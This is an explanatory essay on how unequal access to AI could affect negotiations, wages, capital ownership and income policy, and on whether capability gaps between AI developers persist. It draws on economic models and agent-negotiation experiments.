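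Cheaper AI may not even make contests cheaper. Suppose two equally matched sides are fighting over a sum V, and a unit of AI costs p. Each side will keep buying until one more unit costs as much as it adds to expected winnings, which at r = 1 happens when

V × y / (x + y)² = p

Since the sides are equal, x = y, and the equation reduces to px = V/4, so each side spends a quarter of the sum in dispute. If the sum is $4,000, they spend $1,000 each and have the same even chance of winning as if neither had spent anything. The amount they spend doesn't depend on the price of AI. If AI gets ten times cheaper, each side buys ten times as much and still spends $1,000.

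These results all come from a model, and nobody has measured r for hospital bills. The formula also treats both sides' cases as equally good. If the hospital charged twice for the same scan, she needs an AI that can find the duplicate, and after that the number of units the insurer has matters very little.

### Experiments with unequal agents

Sharp and colleagues distinguish the availability, quality and quantity of AI agents. Someone may have no usable agent, a worse one, or only one when her opponent has a thousand. They cite research in which several limited agents together outperform a more advanced one, and other research in which nearly identical agents repeat one another's work and add little. Heavily overlapping agents would mean a low r in the formula, so the insurer's thousand copies might help it less than one would expect.

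Most experiments have tested the effect of model quality. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and property. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost. To test mismatches, they used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three others as weak ones. Weak buyers facing the strong seller paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did. Weak sellers facing the strong buyer got 9.5% less on average, and the worst of them, GPT-3.5, got 14% less. The sellers' profits must have fallen by a larger percentage than these sale prices did. The comparison covers only 39 negotiations with an average price of about $1.4 million, so it mostly reflects the expensive deals. All the models are also now old.

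Some of the weak agents' mistakes had little to do with their opponents' skill. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded the buyer's budget in nearly 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Several models told the seller their budget when asked, and then agreed to pay more than the list price. Zhu and colleagues worry about consumers who bargain with small models on their own devices against merchants with large models in the cloud. Mostaque's and Gattupalli's designs would put the laundry owner in roughly the same position as these consumers.

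In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded people's actual belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then traded for a week without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Anthropic honored only the deals from one all-Opus market, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

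People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average price of $20.05. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results from the Haiku market. This was a pilot with volunteers from a company that charges more for its stronger models, but the ratings suggest that the laundry owner might not notice if her agent is losing her money.

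A much larger experiment found that the more capable model does not always get the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. Among models from the same company, the more capable one got the larger share of the joint gain, and swapping which one was the seller changed the split by about 17 percentage points. This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's top model, though highly capable, was the weakest seller against other companies' models and kept only 27% of the gain.

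Knowing more than the other side doesn't guarantee a better deal either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side cared about. The agents understood the information and responded to it but did not reliably get better terms, and the opening offers heavily influenced the final terms.

Experiments have produced different results on how much an agent's instructions matter. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Liang and Xu found that the patience written into the agents' instructions explained 90% of the variation in shares that their design produced. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote the instructions for their buyer and seller agents themselves, and results varied at least as much as when people bargained in person. The paper calls skill at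 writing these instructions "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality. If so, two people with the same guaranteed model could get quite different results from it.

None of this gives a value for r, because the experiments varied the model or its instructions rather than the quantity of AI, and measured prices and shares rather than wins. They do show that a weaker agent often costs its owner money, typically a few per cent or somewhat over ten per cent of the price, and occasionally much more.

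### Who uses AI now

Good measurements of unequal use are still scarce. Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking how many people use agents in each income group and region, and comparing free agents with premium ones on the same tasks. Frazier cites a Washington Post report from August 2026 that rich people in affluent parts of the United States use AI more, while disadvantaged regions have lagged. He also cites Microsoft's estimate that 80% of Fortune 500 companies use AI agents. But counts of users don't show how much each one uses AI, since a company that spends millions of dollars on tokens and a shopkeeper with a free chatbot both count as one.

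Sharp and colleagues point to rapid growth in the use of ChatGPT in low- and middle-income countries, which they attribute to people being able to simply type what they want. But using it can cost more in some languages, because models split the same content into more tokens. 24tv.ua's *Штучний інтелект коштує дешевше, якщо ви спілкуєтеся цією мовою* reports on a study by the Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research. Among twenty major languages, the most expensive need 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens as the cheapest for the same content. Across 200 languages, the gap reaches 17-fold in some models, and languages with rarer scripts, such as Burmese and Khmer, do particularly badly.

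These differences are in cost rather than use, but they would affect any guarantee measured in tokens. If everyone got a million tokens a month, someone whose language needed five times as many tokens for the same text would get a fifth as much work done. The extra tokens also fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) sooner, so the beginning of a long conversation is lost earlier. A fair allowance would have to adjust for language, or guarantee completed tasks instead of tokens.

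Frazier fears that the United States could become a "tokenocracy", in which justice, opportunity and self-government go to those with the largest AI budgets. He illustrates this forecast with an invented case. Maria runs a taqueria in Laredo, and her free chatbot cuts her off after five exchanges. Her landlord's lawyer has used AI to draft her eviction notice, her insurer has used it to deny her claim, and her biggest competitor has used it to undercut her prices.

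### Whether a floor matters more than the gap

One reply to Frazier is that Maria's main problem is the five exchanges. With a decent AI, she would be far better off than she is now, even if her landlord had a better one. This is plainly right for diagnoses and lessons, and there is some evidence for it in bargaining. In Liang and Xu's experiment, 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models ended in contracts that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the best. Guaranteeing everyone a mid-range model would have prevented nearly all of those losses, though someone using one might still have got a smaller share of the gain than someone with the best model.

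Eviction is a harder test because the landlord usually has a lawyer and the tenant usually doesn't. Frazier says representation cuts the chance of removal by 35 percentage points, but that figure comes from a study of immigrants facing deportation, not tenants. The study shows that going from no help to a lawyer can make a big difference when the other side is already well equipped, but we can't infer from it how much of that difference an AI could make.

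Some of the help a lawyer gives a tenant is useful almost regardless of the landlord's resources. An AI could fill in the form, tell her when she has to reply, and spot that the landlord gave her ten days when the law requires thirty. A better AI on the landlord's side can't change the date on a notice he has already sent, but it could stop him from making the mistake next time, so tenants would gain less from catching such mistakes as landlords started to use AI too. Landlords might also file more cases if each one cost them less to prepare.

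If the two sides then negotiate over $3,000 of unpaid rent, a weaker agent might cost the tenant 2% ($60), as it did Zhu and colleagues' buyers, or about 12% ($360), as it did the Haiku buyers in Project Deal. Either loss would hurt, but much less than losing her home because she missed a deadline. The comparison is loose, because a tenant can't walk away from her flat as easily as a shopper can from a used bike. If the case depends on which side a judge believes, she may also need someone to speak for her in court.

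*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions another way to address the gap, certifying agents so that people's agents deal only with others of similar ability. A landlord with a stronger agent would have no reason to agree unless a court made him. The paper leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than the kinds we already have, and eviction courts are already unequal without AI.

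The quality of the advice may not be the main obstacle. Frazier cites research by Julian Nyarko of Stanford in which law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over those of other law professors 75% of the time. But the professors were judging written answers, and people who represent themselves are often unsure whether they may use AI at all. Frazier's proposal most needs evidence from a trial comparing outcomes for tenants with an AI, with a lawyer and with neither, but he cites none.

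Some tenants have no defence and can't pay. Even a perfect legal assistant could do little for them except win some time. Reselling an equal share of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would bring in less than a dollar a day, which wouldn't cover the rent.

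## Who would own the machines and earn the income

Equal access to AI wouldn't necessarily give an income to a tenant who can't pay her rent. Suppose the laundry owner keeps the books of three neighbouring shops in the evenings and charges $25 an hour. Universal basic intelligence would let her do the work faster. But the three shopkeepers would have the same AI and could ask it to keep their books instead.

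### The ceiling on wages

If an AI uses 2 million tokens to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, and a million tokens cost $5, a shopkeeper can get that work done for $10. If the AI does it as well as the bookkeeper, he has no reason to pay her more than that, and she will lose the work if she insists on $25.

If the price of tokens halves every year, this ceiling drops to $5 after one year and about $0.31 after five. If the price falls 40% a year, as Zhu estimated from list prices, the ceiling after five years would be $0.78, and if it falls tenfold each year, the ceiling would be a hundredth of a cent.

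She could respond by using AI to keep the books of a hundred shops. But every other bookkeeper could do the same, and the shopkeepers would already have AI themselves. Competition would push the price of the service down towards the price of the tokens, so it would be hard for her to earn much. The shopkeepers would gain from cheaper bookkeeping, and the owners of the chips would collect the money spent on tokens.

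The real ceiling is somewhat looser. If a shopkeeper has to spend ten minutes checking the AI's work and values his time at $30 an hour, the AI costs him $15 rather than $10. The ceiling also applies to a task rather than a person, so the laundry owner could give up bookkeeping and press more shirts, though other former bookkeepers might do the same. And if everything she buys became cheaper as fast as tokens did, 31 cents would buy what $10 buys now. Her rent probably wouldn't fall that fast, because AI can't increase the supply of land in her neighbourhood.

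### How far wages could fall

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where the ceiling would end up. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, makes two assumptions. AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. In the long run, a worker whom AI can replace then earns

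wage = A × CEU

CEU stands for "compute-equivalent units", the computing power needed to replace a worker in the most demanding work she can do. A is the value of what one more unit of computing power would produce. In the bookkeeping example, the 2 million tokens correspond to CEU and the $5 per million to A.

Restrepo assumes that the computing needed for each kind of work settles at some level above zero, and shows that A does too. Keeping a shop's books then always takes a chip away from other work, so the ceiling eventually stops falling, whereas in the bookkeeping example it halves forever.

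But the share of all income that goes to workers does fall towards zero in this model, because the number of workers stays the same while computing power keeps growing. The share can't exceed

human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

where human compute is the computing power it would take to replace everyone. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, so 8 billion brains would perform roughly 10^26 to 10^28. The 2023 estimate he uses for all the world's computers is 10^21. If replacing a person took as much computing as a brain does, people would still earn almost everything at that level. Machine compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match human compute. At 3.4-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI thinks the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing, that would take between nine and thirteen years. This is only an extrapolation,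 and replacing a bookkeeper may take far less computing than a whole brain.

Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would never earn less than they did before AGI, because some of them could otherwise withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Individual workers could still earn less. If computing power is scarce during the transition, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the obstacle is instead finding the algorithms, firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how, and the workers who did that task can suddenly lose much of their income.

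Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, get a bleaker result. In their model, production consists of many small tasks, and machines take over the computationally simple ones first. The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of any of them holds back the rest. As long as only people can do the hardest tasks, human work is scarce and well paid. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding displaced workers into the remaining tasks. Investment raises wages by giving each worker more machines to work with. Wages rise or fall depending on whether investment keeps up with automation.

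| Scenario | Tasks that machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Grow roughly in step with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many at once, then the rest slowly | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

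These simulations are not forecasts. Korinek and Suh took the 20-year and 5-year figures from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023.

After a collapse, workers in this model earn what they could produce without machines. With Korinek and Suh's chosen values, that is about 36% of the starting wage. This doesn't contradict Restrepo's guarantee, because his comparison is with an economy whose only input is human work. The workers in his zone without AI don't need tools or buildings, but real workers do and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, the rent on a unit of capital roughly triples by the time wages have collapsed.

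### Who would get the rest

Companies that make AI models might not be the long-run winners. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, treat production as a combination of physical machines and instructions for using them:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Y is output and K is physical capital, including chips and robots. The instructions can come from human thinking, H, or from AI software. If AI remains useless without people, or if people remain necessary for some essential tasks, human thinking becomes the scarce input. Workers then keep a stable share of income, and AI software's share shrinks towards zero.

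If AI can do every essential task, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. Software's share does too, because software is easy to copy onto any suitable hardware. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of chips, robots and other equipment, though software companies might take a very large share for a while before that happens.

Americans own this kind of capital very unequally. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, puts the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies it is well over 0.9, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of the population has about half its wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which are no use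 for making robots.

Trammell and Patel build on a claim in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), by the economist Thomas Piketty, that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and get better returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich bought more hammers, there were only so many workers to use them, so the return on each hammer fell and wages rose. But robots can use hammers too, so with full automation the owners could keep adding capital without lowering its returns or raising wages. If everyone then saved at the same rate and got the same returns, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

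Small differences in returns would widen the gap further. If two equal fortunes grow at 10% and 8% a year, the first will be more than six times as large as the second after a century. The rich already have access to investments that other people don't, and the share of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

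Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that capital could become a good substitute for labour without taking all the income. Its share might rise to 50%, 60% or 70% and stop there. For the share to approach 100%, capital would have to grow without limit, so investors would have to find each additional machine worth buying however many already existed. Rapid progress could prevent this by making machines obsolete sooner. At 5% interest, someone who buys a $100,000 robot gives up $5,000 a year. If the robot also loses 10% of its value in a year, it has to earn $15,000 that year to be worth buying. If next year's model cuts its value by 40% instead, it has to earn $45,000.

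Albrecht also thinks that capital taxes would hurt workers while labour still matters. If a tax discourages people from buying machines, each worker has fewer to work with and earns less. This is a serious objection to introducing a heavy capital tax early, but not if wages have already collapsed, because in Korinek and Suh's model adding machines would then no longer raise them.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi objects that Trammell and Patel leave some assumptions unstated, including that the world continues to support human life. They do say they are only exploring what would follow from Piketty's model in an automated economy, but that makes their conclusion about taxes conditional too.

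The labour share can also be a poor guide to how well workers would live. In Restrepo's model, the share goes to zero while total wages stay at or above their old level. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of a resource such as land to their model, capital eventually stops growing and workers keep a share above zero, but their wages still fall to what a unit of capital earns.

### What could keep human earnings up

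Some people will want a human to do certain jobs even if a machine could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, if there were enough such jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages would keep growing even when full automation is technically possible.

Restrepo is less hopeful. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that knew them perfectly, never got tired and matched the best therapists. He grants that making up for the missing human touch might take a lot of extra computing, but argues that the therapist's wage would still have a ceiling, though a higher one. Hospitality and live performance might stay with people, but in his model wages for such work don't rise.

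The disagreement depends on what the customer is paying for. A machine might eventually do well enough for a widow who wants someone to listen to her patiently. But if she wants a priest at her husband's funeral because he is a person who shares her faith, no amount of computing will replace him, and Restrepo's ceiling doesn't apply. Nobody knows what share of people's spending goes to work they value because a person does it. That share would have to be large enough to employ the people who had lost other work, or competition among them would push down their wages.

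Growiec and colleagues note that a shortage of robots could temporarily benefit manual workers, since human hands may take longer to replace than brains. The laundry owner might lose her evening bookkeeping to AI years before a machine can fold a fitted sheet as cheaply as she does. But if AI took over most office work at once, many office workers would look for manual jobs, and the price of folding sheets could fall before any robot arrived. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's scenario of a bout of automation, wages recover only because some tasks remain difficult to automate and investment eventually catches up.

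A shortage of chips or power plants can protect workers for a while, because it raises the cost of the AI that would replace them. In Korinek and Suh's model, a permanent shortage of something nobody can make more of, such as land, hurts workers instead. It limits how much capital the economy can accumulate, so investment falls behind automation. When they added a fixed resource that receives 10% of income to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about 10 years instead of rising forever, and labour stopped being scarce after 25.

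Owners of land and minerals could eventually benefit, but natural resources currently account for only about 5% of global income. Trammell and Patel point out that even if the poorest countries owned all of these resources, those countries' share of global income would probably stay near 5% for a long time.

Faster science would help workers more. In Korinek and Suh's model, the returns to both labour and capital rise when AI speeds up technological progress. Restrepo's equations imply that wages also rise once AI does research, though more slowly than the economy grows. Korinek and Suh also find that workers could gain a great deal if a country deliberately slowed automation, but the country would give up a growing fraction of its output.

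### Basic income or a share in the machines

If wages collapsed, people would need another source of income. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that "universal basic income could be financed through taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" instead. Altman told The Atlantic in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, and he now favours universal basic compute or public wealth funds. Trials of basic income have generally found that it makes people more secure and has little effect on how much they work, but no country has made one permanent.

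Leaving aside income that goes abroad, Growiec and colleagues write people's disposable income as

income = (1 − τ_K) × capital income + (1 − τ_H) × wages + (1 − τ_AI) × AI income + T

The τs are tax rates, and T is an equal payment to everyone. On its own, T reduces the ratio between two people's incomes but not the gap in dollars. If one earns $10,000 and another $100,000, paying each of them $10,000 leaves them $90,000 apart, but the richer one now has 5.5 times as much instead of ten times. The payment's full effect on inequality depends on who pays for it.

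If AI can do all essential work, wages and software income become negligible, and inequality depends almost entirely on capital. Growiec and colleagues measure it by the variance of people's incomes relative to the average, which approaches

(1 − τ_K)² × variance of capital income

when a tax on capital pays for T. A 50% tax therefore cuts the variance to a quarter.

Universal basic capital reduces the variance of capital income directly, by giving everyone a share of the capital. If half of all capital belonged equally to everyone, incomes would be exactly as unequal as under the 50% tax. For the period when people still do some essential work, Growiec and colleagues use the formula

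inequality = π² × V_K + (1 − π)² × V_H + 2π(1 − π) × C

where π is capital's share of income, V_K and V_H are the inequality in capital and in skills, and C measures how far the same people have both. Suppose that V_K is 4, V_H is 0.5 and C is zero, and that universal basic capital cuts V_K to 1. If capital receives 40% of income, total inequality falls from 0.82 to 0.34. If it receives everything, inequality falls from 4 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters more who owns capital as wages shrink.

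Universal basic income and universal basic capital would differ more in practice. A basic income set in dollars shrinks relative to the economy unless the government keeps raising it. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows 18% a year, a rate that would make it 27 times as large in twenty years. A payment that started at 20% of average income would then be worth less than 1% of it. The government could tie the payment to capital income, but owners of capital would have good reason to lobby against that. Universal basic capital grows automatically with the capital stock.

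Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their shares or collect other people's, or ownership would become concentrated again. Altman, by contrast, liked universal basic compute partly because people could resell it. Under the ban, someone behind on her rent could spend the dividend but couldn't sell the share.

| Remedy | Who pays | As the economy grows | What a government could take back |
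|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income set in dollars | Taxpayers | Shrinks relative to average income | The payment, in any budget |
| Basic income tied to capital income | Owners of capital, through a tax | Grows with capital income | The payment, or its link to capital income |
| Universal basic capital | Owners of firms, who give up part of them | Grows with the capital stock | The shares themselves, which people would probably notice |
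| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Governments and AI companies to decide | Grows with the fund's investments | The dividends, or the fund |
| Share pledges by Anthropic and Musk | The companies or their shareholders | Grow with the value of one company | Part of the value, through taxes |

A tax on tokens would be easy to measure but might not raise money for long. Growiec and colleagues expect it to become irrelevant as software's share of income shrinks. They also discuss a proposal to make companies buy permits before they build robots or chips and to divide the revenue equally among citizens. The permits would work much like a capital tax but would be harder to avoid, because companies would have to pay before they built anything.

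### Funds that depend on AI companies

OpenAI's proposal, which Futurism quotes, would give every citizen a "stake in AI-driven economic growth" through a public wealth fund. The fund would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the initial money would come from.

That initial sum would have to be enormous. Paying 340 million Americans $12,000 a year would cost about $4 trillion, and a fund that earned 4% a year would need about $100 trillion to cover it. In October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", as Mint reported, but that fund is meant to address problems that AI causes, so it isn't a form of universal basic capital. Musk said he intended to give "every kid in America" one share in SpaceX the following year. If a company worth $1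 trillion divided 5% of its shares among all Americans, each would get about $147 in shares, which would earn about $6 a year at 4%. The former US labour secretary Robert Reich, whom Knight quotes, includes a much larger fund among the options, one that would own half of all AI shares.

Futurism objects that OpenAI's plan would tie the public's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. It argues that workers need health care, food and housing that don't depend on the stock market. This is a strong objection to using such a fund in place of a safety net, because someone who lives on dividends can't wait five years for share prices to recover. Spreading the investments across many industries, as OpenAI suggests, would reduce the risk but not remove it. A fund could also pay out less than it earned in good years and save the rest for bad ones.

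A fund that owned shares in AI companies could work as insurance. Growiec and colleagues cite an argument that these shares would pay most in the futures where AI takes the most work, when people would need the money most. The insurance would fail if AI took the work but competition drove prices so low that AI companies made little profit. In Growiec and colleagues' own model, income moves from software to hardware, which is a reason for the fund to own chip factories, power plants and robots as well as AI companies. A basic income paid from a capital tax would also be vulnerable to falling profits, because the tax would raise less. To keep payments level, the government would have to borrow or tax something steadier.

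### Countries without the machines

If the laundry owner lived in a country with no AI companies and few data centres, a fund for American citizens would do nothing for her. Poor countries have tended to catch up with rich ones by importing equipment that made their plentiful labour more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop under full automation, because investors would no longer need the labour. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it had at the start.

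Her government would also have trouble taxing capital. If returns are 5% a year, an investor who starts with equal amounts at home and abroad and puts all new money abroad takes around a decade to have twice as much there as at home. If returns are 100%, it takes one year. Fully automated factories could also be located almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to coordinate their taxes, but they expect this to become harder, because the country that attracted the most capital could soon outgrow all the others.

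Growiec and colleagues describe two approaches that depend less on where the machines are. A country could tax consumption, including spending on foreign AI, and pay the proceeds out equally. Or it could make companies contribute to a universal basic capital fund in proportion to their sales in the country, so that moving a data centre abroad would not reduce their contribution. A foreign supplier might still stop selling in a small country rather than give up part of its ownership.

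## Whether a wide spread of capability would last

A small country that lost its foreign AI supplier could run an open-weight model on whatever chips it had, and perhaps train models of its own. If it started only a few months behind the leaders, whether it was still close to them ten years later would depend largely on how much good AI helps people build better AI.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

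A common way to model this kind of progress is the equation

dA/dt = gA^b

A is capability and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. The constant g stands for everything else that affects that speed, such as staff and chips, and b measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. At b = 0, existing capability doesn't help, so AI improves by the same amount every year. At b = 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement, so growth is exponential.

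If a leader and a follower both obey this equation with the same g, the follower reaches each level of capability a fixed number of months after the leader. A four-month lead therefore stays four months whatever b is, but b determines how much more capability the leader has. At b = 1, if capability doubles every four months, the leader always has twice as much as the follower. The follower's chances in a dispute would then never change, because the contest formula depends only on the ratio between the two sides.

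The ratio shrinks towards 1 when b is below 1 and grows without limit when b is above 1. In each row of this table, the leader starts four months ahead with twice the follower's capability.

| b | Ratio at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 65 |

In the last row, the leader's capability becomes infinite after about four years and eight months, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this problem arises partly because the equation treats progress as continuous. In reality, researchers or machines have to finish one improvement before they can use it to make the next. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, capability can still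 grow faster than exponentially, but it can't become infinite in a finite time.

Ord thinks it plausible that capability would first grow exponentially at the speed of human research, then accelerate as AI took over more of the work. Once the time between generations of AI stopped falling, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually level off. If the doubling time fell from four months to one, a leader four months ahead would go from having twice the follower's capability to having 16 times as much. The follower would catch up four months after the leader reached the plateau, unless the leader had used its lead to stop it.

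The value of b also depends on how capability is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Nobody has the scale that would be useful to the laundry owner, which would show how often the insurer's AI beats hers.

### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

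Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have made a rough attempt to find out whether b is above 1. (Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build better AI.) They hold chips and human staff constant and ask whether progress would still speed up. It would if

return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of efficiency > 1

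Efficiency here means algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. By one estimate it has tripled each year. Research inputs have also roughly tripled each year, so the first factor is about 1. To estimate the third factor, Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's capability index, on which a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. The middle factor therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

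Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and the estimate spreads that fourfold gain over the 16 points. The gain would need to have been roughly tenfold over the same period to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain.

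This suggests that the feedback can't yet sustain an acceleration by itself, but the result is fragile. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

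The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and AI companies' figures suggest that the effect is growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing all their code themselves, to copying short snippets from chatbots, to having agents write and edit entire files. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, each Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

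OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a blogger, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which its median researcher's AI use rises from close to zero in February to about $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that the sharp rise from late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

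These figures mostly measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they make progress. A researcher who spends $600 a day on AI may be running many experiments that don't work, and eight times as much code may not contain eight times as many good ideas. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps harvest apples but picks only the low-hanging ones.

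Enthusiasts have long competed to train a small language model called NanoGPT as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that METR had six AI models try to improve a version that people had already heavily optimised, with up to $10,000 to spend, and the models made only small contributions. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work to gain another 1%, though it considers that figure very uncertain.

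The feedback might also be strong for some abilities and weak for others. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first at tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as making code run faster. The leading company could then pull far ahead in software and mathematics without getting much better at persuading an insurer's claims department, so a country that fell behind in AI research might still have good AI legal assistants.

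### How a leader could pull away

Even if b is below 1, a leader can pull away with a larger g. Companies add chips and staff every year, and those with the most customers can afford to add the most. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop from revenue to chips to better AI in their theory but not in their estimate, so the overall feedback could be stronger than 9% a point suggests. Large suppliers also have lower average costs, as the electricity comparison showed.

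Control of chips could matter even more if ideas stopped being scarce. If AI could suggest a thousand promising changes to a training method every hour, someone would still have to test them, and a company with ten times as many chips could test ten times as many. Cunningham and colleagues list this need for experiments among the best reasons to doubt that AI research will accelerate by itself. But the same bottleneck would favour whoever already had the chips. A follower could hire brilliant researchers, or copy them in software, and still have to wait for the computing capacity to test their ideas.

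MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, followed by explosive industrial growth. Their main reason is that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. They also warn that power could become extremely concentrated in a way that would be hard to reverse.

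If only a leading group had such growth, it could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and grows 30% a year, while everyone else grows 3%. After ten years it produces 77% of the total, and after twenty years 97%. It could then outspend all other countries combined on chips, research and weapons, even though none of them had become poorer.

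But if the other countries adopted the technology after five years and then also grew 30% a year, the leader's share would level off at about 52%. This is the case of b = 1 again, in which a delay leaves the followers behind by a fixed ratio. The leader ends up with nearly everything only if it keeps the technology from others for a long time, or if growth keeps accelerating so that a five-year delay leaves them behind by a larger and larger ratio.

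MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to act before this begins. They propose spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and ensuring that many parties keep access to frontier AI.

### How followers keep up

The growth equation treats each developer as working alone, but followers can learn from the leader. Engineers who change jobs take ideas with them. A rival can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, to gain part of that model's ability without repeating all the research. If the stronger model is open-weight, the rival can download it.

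Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compared models on a benchmark called WeirdML. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the first really capable open one, DeepSeek-R1, followed only four months later, though it was still weaker. Estimates of the gap since then vary with the kind of task.

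| What Epoch AI measured | Published | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Overall capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match frontier models within a year of their release. At that pace, the laundry owner could run something like today's best model in her back room next autumn.

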